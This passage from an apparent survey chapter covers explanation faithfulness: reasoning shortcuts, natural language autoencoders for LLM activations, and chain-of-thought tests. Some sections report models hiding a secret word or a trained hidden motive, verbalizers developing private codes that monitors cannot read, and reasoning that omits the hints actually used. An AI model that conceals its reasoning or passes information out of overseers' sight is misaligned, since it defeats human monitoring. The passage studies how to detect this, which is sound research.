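a(0) + a(1) = 1 and a(0) + a(2) = 2.

If a(0) is 0, then a(1) must be 1 and a(2) must be 2, and all three readings are correct. If a(0) is 1, then a(1) must be 0 and a(2) must be 1, and the network computes the two sums as 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. No other value of a(0) works, because a(1) would have to be negative. So exactly two solutions fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the data favours the correct one.

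Marconato and colleagues call the false solution a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that the outputs are as good as they can be but the concepts are wrong. The network does output 1 because it read a 1 and a 0. Changing either reading would change the sum as arithmetic predicts, so intervening on the readings would not reveal the error.

The same problem could arise in a self-driving car with a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, but its explanation is "red light" even when it stops for a pedestrian. If a designer then reused the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would also fail to stop for pedestrians.

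### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true concepts in an input, β the rule that turns concepts into an output, and α a map from the true concepts to the ones the network reads. Marconato and colleagues count the maps that give perfect outputs:

Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of these maps is the truth and the rest are shortcuts. In the digit example, a network that can read each of three images as any of ten digits has 1,000 possible maps, and the count is 2.

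More data removes shortcuts only if the rule distinguishes the concepts. Suppose the training data include every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map. If M combinations lead to the same output, the network can map each of them to any of the M without changing the output, which gives M^M possibilities. For the car, three combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop" and one means "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps always give the right output, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the task is to decide whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, each answer has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such maps.

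The problem is worse when the receiver is also learned, as with invented symbols, because the receiver can adapt to any renaming of the symbols. This is why Lewis's game with three signals has six equally good signalling systems.

The count shows that shortcuts exist, but not that networks learn them in training. Marconato and colleagues tested this by training networks on every combination of concepts with three neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog computes outputs with probabilistic logic, logic tensor networks use a continuous version of logic, and the semantic loss penalises a network for breaking the rules. They kept 30 nearly perfect networks for each method. All of the networks had learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, and between 82.9 and 100 per cent had learned one on digit addition.

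### Remedies

Restricting how the network reads its input can remove many shortcuts. Suppose the same small network reads each of the three bits without access to the others. The only false map that distinguishes 0 from 1 swaps them in all three places, which turns every odd count into an even one, so only the true map fits the task. When Marconato and colleagues forced their networks to read each concept separately, none learned a shortcut on either task.

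This restriction was not enough when the data had gaps. In another experiment, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers added three remedies: having the network rebuild the image from its reading, rewarding it for using all the digits about equally often, and labelling some of the digits. The table scores the digits by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

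| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuilding the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Using all digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without further remedies, the methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but got almost every digit wrong. No single remedy worked for any method, and even combining all of them failed for the semantic loss.

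Training the network to rebuild the image helps only against some shortcuts. It rules out the one in the digit example, where the network reads both 0 and 2 as 1 and so loses the difference between them. It doesn't rule out swapping two names, because the network still keeps all the information needed to rebuild the input. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) likewise concludes that a reconstruction term may not rule out every shortcut.

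A second task that uses the same concepts can be more effective. If the network in the digit example also had to multiply, it would read 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and get 1 instead of 0. In a similar experiment with three pairs of digits, networks trained only to add had digit scores of about 0, while those trained to add and multiply scored at least 98.3. Finding a second task that separates the right concepts is difficult.

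On real driving scenes, concept labels made the biggest difference. DeepProbLog predicted four actions, such as stopping or turning left, from 21 yes-or-no concepts. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. With the labels, which neuro-symbolic designers had hoped to do without, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses *prototypes*, which are reference points in the network's internal space. The network assigns each concept the value whose prototype is nearest to the input in that space. The paper's guarantees assume that inputs with different concept values are well separated there.

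Another approach is to warn users about shortcuts that remain. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) builds on the fact that, for methods based on probabilistic logic, a mixture of perfect solutions is also perfect. An equal mixture of the two solutions to the digit example would read an image of 0 followed by an image of 1 as "0, 1" half the time and "1, 0" half the time. The sum is always 1, so the network can output it with full confidence and still show that the digits are uncertain. This works only if the network predicts the two digits jointly. If it drew each digit independently, it would also produce "0, 0" and "1, 1", and half its sums would be wrong.

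### Measuring shortcuts, and the theory so far

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks that have reasoning shortcuts. Rsbench measures whether a trained network's concepts and outputs are correct, and it can count a task's shortcuts before training. In the paper's tests, both neuro-symbolic and purely neural networks had trouble learning correct concepts.

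Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) summarize the theory in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview revised in August 2026. The main negative result is that even unlimited data cannot guarantee the right concepts if a rule gives the same output for different concepts and the network can learn any map. The main positive result, which they credit to Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), is that a network with perfect outputs must have the right concepts if the count of shortcuts is zero. The positive result requires the rule layer to be less confident about a mixture of concepts with different outputs than about the concepts themselves, which holds for probabilistic logic.

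Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a network that reads every part of the input in the same way can learn the right concepts if repeating one value throughout the input gives a different output for each value. Addition meets this condition. If the data include each digit added to itself, then a(c) + a(c) must equal c + c, so a(c) must be c. The two sums in the original example allow a shortcut because neither adds a digit to itself. Asking whether exactly one of two bits is 1 fails the condition, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 give the same answer.

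Two newer analyses treat the problem as a set of constraints on the map. He and Li (2025) showed that a task is learnable exactly when the constraints have one solution. When there are several, the error in the concepts depends on how much the solutions differ. Takemura and colleagues (2026) identified a necessary condition for learnability, which is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid map into another. This condition is not sufficient. In the digit example, no swap turns the true reading into the false one, yet both fit the data.

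These results assume that the rules are correct and that the listed concepts determine the output. Even then, Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent shortcuts without extensive labelling.

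## Does it help if the symbols are ordinary words?

Somebody had to write the glosses for the bank's letters A and B. If the sender wrote English sentences instead, readers wouldn't need glosses, because they already know what the words normally mean. But a network might not use the words in their normal sense, as Havrylov and Titov warned about "red". Researchers have studied this problem in models that describe another model's internal numbers in English, and in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

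### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the first of these methods. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an *activation*, the vector that a language model holds for one token at one layer. It consists of two other language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activation in place of a word's usual vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* estimates the activation from the description alone.

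If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training minimises

L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

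The reconstructor is trained with gradient descent. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error.

L does not require the description to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a *warm start*. They gave snippets of text to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 and asked what a model reading each snippet would be thinking about at the end. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style, then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

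The descriptions have been useful in practice. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as non-native speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account, reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one.

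In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They applied NLAs to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

### The bottleneck is in the explainer

The text is a bottleneck between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, but not inside the model they explain. That model is frozen and never receives the text, so an NLA explains it post hoc, as a saliency map does.

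The bottleneck is also wide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a description of 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits.

Researchers have to turn a description back into a vector to connect it to the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as replacing "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead.

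This shows that the direction the reconstructor associates with the edit can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because adding a "mouse" direction might make any text more likely to mention mice. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes.

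A second experiment avoided putting the desired word into the edit. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, made odd numbers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest more cautiously that the added vector may act like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. That would connect the activation to the choice, but the activation could still be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

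### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about names or details. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

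Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is correct. Suppose a bank clerk always calls one loan file "the dentist's", although the applicant is a plumber. A colleague who knows this will still fetch the right file.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "steady income" with "no steady income" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses σ before reading, then

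R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z).

Every reconstruction score is unchanged, although a person would now read the opposite of the original description. Therefore, no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. This is the same problem as the bank's swapped glosses, except that here the glosses come from the dictionary.

The proof does not show that training produces such relabellings. Denamganaï also cites more direct evidence about trained NLAs, from an experiment in which researchers trained two of them on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other, the researchers asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. A language model then judged how many of each NLA's claims fitted the text.

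| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible while improving its score. Reconstruction may have stayed good because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the reconstruction may depend on that word. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to use. These NLAs had little training data, and their claims were much less plausible than those of Anthropic's NLAs, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to larger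 systems, but they show that a good score is possible with almost no true claims.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims a reconstruction relies on. Dingeto first rescales the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations:

r = (cos(R(z), h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that do not belong to them. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. The *claim flip* then changes a single claim c to a false alternative, such as "forest" to "market", and measures the drop:

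Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped).

If the drop exceeds a threshold such as 0.05, Dingeto calls the claim *grounded*, meaning that the reconstruction relies on it.

The edit must change nothing else. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor did this only 68.4 per cent of the time. Most of its faulty edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. Dingeto therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3 per cent of the time.

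Descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were detectably grounded (1.6 per cent with a stricter threshold and 4.2 per cent with a looser one). The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

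The score seems to come mostly from the general topic. Paraphrasing the descriptions reduced it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking the nouns and other content words reduced it to 0.04. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation. Linear decoders trained directly on the activation recovered specific facts about 6 per cent of the time after correcting for chance, compared with about 18 per cent for the topic.

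Grounding in this sense concerns the reconstructor, not the model under study, so the reconstruction could rely on a claim that has no effect on the model's output.

### Private codes

A claim can also be grounded but false. To study such cases using activations whose content was known exactly, Dingeto trained small models on stories with a fixed template. Each story named a person, a place and an object, then mentioned an activity and a final discovery. The NLA read the activation after the first three details but before the last two.

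In one case, the NLA described a story about Mia in a forest with a compass. The reconstruction scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | What the story said | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction relied on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" mattered most, but the story had not yet mentioned any activity, so the activation could not have contained one. The word must have carried other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor. Dingeto calls this a *private code* and found such codes in all five runs of standard training. Rationale models can similarly use commas to pass on a verdict, but "market", unlike a comma, looks like a real explanation.

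A *reader swap* can show whether a code is private. Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions and repeated the claim flips with it. If "market" had its normal meaning, flipping it should affect both. Where the original pair had used codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not just due to a weaker reconstructor.

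The evidence on larger NLAs is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops in reconstruction, and they concluded that the descriptions showed little sign of hidden codes. These tests can detect a code that depends on exact phrasing or order. They would probably miss one that uses "market" for "forest", because a good paraphrase or translation would still refer to a market. Denamganaï ran a reader swap between released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's descriptions worked just as well with the outside reader, while Gemma's worked better with their own, a sign that Gemma's NLA uses private conventions.

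### Choosing between true and false accounts

Descriptions without a private code can still be too inaccurate to be useful. For each of about 95 conversations per model, Denamganaï had a language model write one true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. Another language model then tried to pick the true account from the NLA's description. On a scale where 0 means it did no better than with mismatched descriptions and 100 means a perfect ranking, it scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. It scored between 92 and 100 when it read the conversation instead.

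The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. Readers of Qwen's descriptions or activations scored 58 to 74 on that task. This is the difference between identifying and describing that Šekrst and Geld meant.

Denamganaï also tested whether NLA descriptions convey information that the text of a conversation does not reveal. Some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint to determine whether it had caused the model's answer. A linear decoder could find this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models reading them could recover little of the information.

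### Training the model under study

Dingeto tried to fix the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose, but only because the verbalizer changed the form of its sentences, and a separate claim-flip test showed no improvement. Training the model under study to make its activations more like their reconstructions was worse, because it erased facts that a decoder could previously read.

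The remedy that worked was to train the model under study to store chosen facts in an easily readable form. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to one of the model's layers and trains everything together on

language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss,

where the predictors have to recover the chosen facts from the activation and w sets how much this matters. On the template stories, new NLAs for these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes. The description of Mia's story now said "forest" and "compass", and flipping either word, or her name, reduced the score by about 0.33. The model's language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a unit equal to about 1.44 bits).

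The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Dingeto chose 64 common words and tested whether the NLA correctly identified which of them had recently appeared in the text. Its statements were true 44 per cent of the time with RECAP and 6 per cent without it. A linear decoder still recovered the words more reliably than the NLA, so Dingeto recommends checking the NLA's claims against one.

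RECAP works only for facts a designer chose in advance, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the predictors. It also shows only what an activation stores, not whether the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, the chosen facts were readable in the activation, but altering it barely changed the model's behaviour. The method can make an NLA's descriptions more accurate, but it does not turn them into a bottleneck inside the model.

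### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is more plausibly part of the computation. The model reads the words it has already written when producing the next one, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the question also remains in the input, so the model can answer without using the reasoning.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises several early studies showing that this was a real possibility. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without mentioning what had biased them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason mentioned the hints they had used less than 20 per cent of the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones studied.

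Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, remove the bypass. In their *Markovian training*, a model reads a question and writes a limited amount of reasoning, between 50 and 150 tokens depending on the task. The same model must then predict the answer from the reasoning alone, without the question. Let c be the reasoning, a the correct answer and π the model's probability for that answer. The reward is

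ln π(a | c) − ln π′(a | c′),

where π′ and c′ come from a frozen copy of the original model. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The model learns to write better reasoning by reinforcement learning. The reward also depends directly on how the model reads the reasoning, so ordinary gradients can improve that part. A penalty on reasoning that the original model would have found unlikely is meant to keep the text in normal language.

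Viteri and colleagues compared this with training in which the model could still read the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
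| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Removing the question reduced average accuracy from 70.2 to 66.6 per cent, with most of the loss on the exam questions. Closing the bypass therefore lowers accuracy only modestly, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on questions with short answers.

The answers also depended more on the reasoning. When the researchers deleted or garbled parts of it, the model without the question lost on average 8.9 percentage points more accuracy than the other model. It lost 25 points more on the science questions, but slightly less than the other model on addition, because both models failed about half the time there even when only a fifth of the characters were wrong.

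The researchers also gave the reasoning to other language models, including the much smaller and older GPT-2, and found that it became more useful to them as training progressed. Like Dingeto's reader swap, this is evidence against a private code. But the reasoning could still simply state the answer, since GPT-2 could read that too.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method ensures that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, but the model could compute an answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. Similarly, the selector in a rationale model can compute an answer before it selects words.

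### How often written steps drive the answer

Most models still see the question when they answer, so we have to measure how much they use their reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) tested this with puzzles about invented words. Each puzzle listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and asked the model to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each intermediate result.

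They intervened on these results in two ways. First, they replaced a written result with a different one and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer to the one the new result implied 88.2 per cent of the time. Second, they kept the written word but replaced the model's activations for it, at one layer, with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. This produced the predicted answer 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when they replaced activations at random positions.

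Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the reasoning matters. But replacing activations may understate it, because the layers before the replacement still process the original word. When the researchers replaced the activations for a fact that was in the puzzle and needed to solve it, the answer changed as predicted only 83 per cent of the time. The true figure for the written steps could therefore be higher than 76.9 per cent.

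The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps. Replacing activations produced the predicted answer 54.8 per cent of the time overall. The rate fell from 68.4 per cent in two-step puzzles to 29.7 per cent in six-step ones, so the written steps were a less reliable account of the answer in longer puzzles, which are also harder to check by eye.

Jia and Mu, also in September 2026, found much lower rates on standard test questions. They took correct chains of reasoning from Gemma-2-9B, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

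| Test | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of error does not explain the difference. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in both kinds of arithmetic problem, the rate was 3.9 per cent on easy problems and 64.5 per cent on hard ones. They conclude that written reasoning is mostly decorative on easy questions and becomes important on hard ones.

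However, a correct answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the faulty step, or it may have read the step and corrected the error. Jia and Mu used a language model to distinguish these cases, but the share it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on its instructions. The share of wrong answers is much more reliable, and two people who checked a sample agreed in every case. This share measures how often an error in the reasoning reaches the answer, which is not quite the same as how often the model uses its reasoning.

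Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. In the puzzles, each lookup needs the result of the previous one, and the invented words prevent the model from remembering an answer. In a school maths problem, the model can often redo the calculation from the original numbers in the question.

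## Which tests separate faithful symbolic explanations from plausible ones?

A symbolic explanation can be unfaithful because the receiver used something besides the symbols, or because the sender's choice of symbols depended on factors that their glosses leave out. A test of the receiver can miss a fault in the sender, so the right test depends on the suspected fault.

The loan network with the postcode problem is a useful test case because we already know its flaw, just as we know which words were planted in tests of saliency maps. Its sender assigns the symbol A to all 300 applicants with a steady income and to 100 others from a favoured postcode, and B to the remaining 600.

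### Tracing the wiring

The easiest test is to list everything the receiver takes as input, and everything else that contributes to the final output, then check whether any of it depends on the network's input other than through the symbols. This test needs no data, and it would have been enough to find both bypasses in General Electric's tumour segmenter.

A test of faithfulness has to cover the code that runs, not just the diagram. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes an early version of a communication game in which a codebook was supposed to turn the sender's vectors into symbols, but a continuous path, part of the straight-through training method, carried information past the codebook. A control experiment that was supposed to hide from a network whether a digit was odd or even had a similar flaw. It hid only the label, so the network could still get the answer from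 the image.

If a network has a bypass by design, one can measure how much the output depends on it. Debot and Marra's *sidechannel independence score* is the share of outputs that stay the same when the bypass signal no longer depends on the input. On N inputs, the measured score differs from the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra give a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 62, but this formula gives a wider one of about 56 to 64.

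*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead uses Shapley-style values to divide the model's predictive power between the concepts and the bypass, and reports the concepts' share. This share doesn't quite measure how much the output depends on the bypass. If both channels carry the same information, they split the credit, even though removing the bypass might not change the output.

### Shuffling and deleting messages

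Shuffling shows whether the receiver needs the right message. The tester runs the sender on every input, hands the messages out again in random order, and runs the receiver. In the loan network, 40 per cent of the letters are As. An approved applicant therefore gets another A with probability 0.4, and a refused applicant gets another B with probability 0.6. Agreement with the original decisions falls from 100 per cent to

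0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52 per cent.

If the letter alone determines the decision, shuffling the letters across inputs only shuffles the decisions. The expected agreement between the original and new decisions is then Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the share of inputs with output y. The network passes because its agreement matches this value. Higher agreement would suggest that information from the input bypasses the letter and affects the decision.

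Suppose the bank rebuilds the network so that the receiver gets the postcode directly. The sender now gives an A only to the 300 steady earners, and the receiver approves anyone who has an A or lives in the favoured postcode. All 1,000 decisions are the same as before. Suppose 150 applicants live in that postcode, 50 of them steady earners. Shuffling the letters leaves all 150 approved. Of the other 850, about 250 × 0.3 + 600 × 0.7 = 495 keep their original decision. This version fails the test because agreement is 64.5 per cent instead of 52, and it would be 100 per cent if the receiver ignored the letter completely.

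Liu ran the test on a redesigned version of the game in September 2026. The sender saw a private label, and the receiver had to identify it from the message alone. Over six runs totaling 600,000 decisions, the receiver's accuracy was 0.999 with the true messages, 0.503 with shuffled ones and 0.500 with none. Replacing only the message changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. The symbols clearly caused the decisions, but Liu adds that this does not show that people can interpret them, and that the result applies only to this game.

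A network can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its architecture. In Liu's original game, one pair of actions earned the highest reward whatever the sender saw, so the networks learned to repeat it and the messages carried no information. Accuracy in the redesigned game was also 0.500 at first, because training had stopped after 79 updates, but the networks succeeded after 12,500.

Deleting messages is a less reliable test than shuffling them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that a network may fail when its messages are set to zero, even if they contained nothing useful, because it has never received such an input. Shuffling avoids this problem by using only messages that are familiar to the receiver. But if the receiver has other inputs, shuffling can still produce combinations that never occurred in training, such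 as a message about a beaver alongside photographs of telephones.

### Messages that nobody acts on

Many researchers examine a code by checking which messages go with which inputs. Lowe and colleagues call such a relationship *positive signalling*, meaning that the messages vary with what the sender observes or does. *Positive listening* means that the receiver behaves differently because of the message. Lowe and colleagues showed that positive signalling can occur without positive listening.

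Lowe and colleagues had two networks play a game with a table of rewards that changed every round. Both networks could see the whole table, and they exchanged messages before acting at the same time. The researchers measured the mutual information between each network's message and its own next action, for tables of three sizes.

| Training | 2 × 2 table | 4 × 4 table | 8 × 8 table |
|---|---|---|---|
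| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Each network receives random messages instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message outputs left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages seemed to signal each network's next action. But they were just as informative about that action when the other network never received them, so the link between message and action can't have arisen because it was useful to the other network. It arose because each network used the same layers to choose its message and its action. Those layers had learned to separate situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message output varied with the action. Most of the link disappeared when separate networks chose the message and the action.

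To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. For a receiver that observes o besides the message, it is

Σ_m p(m) Σ_a p(a | o, m) log( p(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ),

where m is a message that the tester sets by hand and a is the receiver's action. The final score is an average over many situations. By this measure, changing the message had almost no effect on the other network's action in 89 per cent of games with the smallest table and 99.9 per cent with the largest.

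The comparison has to be made within one situation at a time. Suppose the bank has two equally busy branches with the same mix of applicants, and the receiver knows which branch each file came from. One branch approves As and refuses Bs, and the other does the opposite. Across the whole bank, the letter and the decision are unrelated, even though the letter determines the decision within each branch. Lowe and colleagues criticise an earlier measure of listening for averaging across situations in this way.

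The distinction matters less when the receiver has no other source of information. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, points out that success in a simple picture-naming game depends on a working code. The distinction matters more in larger environments, where messages are only one of several sources of information.

A message can affect a model's choices even when people can hardly interpret it. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma after exchanging lists of ten numbers with no assigned meaning. The models' choices depended on numbers that another model had written to communicate, but in single-round games, random numbers presented in the same way did not affect their choices. The messages often reused numbers from the game's rewards, but people could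 hardly interpret them.

### Swapping symbols between inputs

The simplest intervention changes one symbol by hand. In the loan network, changing an A to a B turns approval into refusal every time, as expected from the glosses for an applicant who loses a steady income, so the network also passes this test. But the test involves only the receiver, and the result would be the same if the sender had assigned A by something unrelated to income, such as the weekday of the applicant's birth.

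An *interchange intervention* also involves the sender, because the replacement value comes from another real input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The test goes as follows.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model, and choose the location L in the network that is supposed to hold S.
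2. Pick a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).
3. Run the causal model on the base input, but with S taken from the source. It gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the source input and save the vector at L.
5. Run the network on the base input, put the saved vector at L, and let the network finish.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If L actually held the sum of all three numbers and the network simply passed that on, the output would be 15. The hypothesis is right about S and L if the two results match for every base input b and source input s:

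Network(b, with L from s) = Model(b, with S from s).

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to values spread over many units and to chains of swaps, in which one swap supplies the value for the next.

In the loan network, L is the letter and S is the applicant's true income status. Suppose the base applicant has a steady income, and the source applicant has none but lives in the favoured postcode. The bank's explanation predicts that the base applicant will be refused a loan after the swap, but the network approves it because the source's letter is an A. Over all pairs of applicants, the prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, since 900 of the 1,000 possible sources have the letter that matches their income. The swap reveals the fault that switching letters by hand missed, but it requires knowing each source's true income.

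Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, which they had trained to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT was right 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for an LSTM. To test whether it followed the logical procedure that had generated the answers, the researchers took 1,000 examples for each step of the procedure and swapped vectors at each candidate location for all million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. The group had to include at least one swap that should change the answer, because otherwise a network that did not use the swapped vector could pass.

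For nearly every step, they found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM, so BERT followed the procedure on part of the data. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal vectors. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, but swaps affected the answer as predicted at only a few, so the information was present without being used, as with the messages that nobody acted on.

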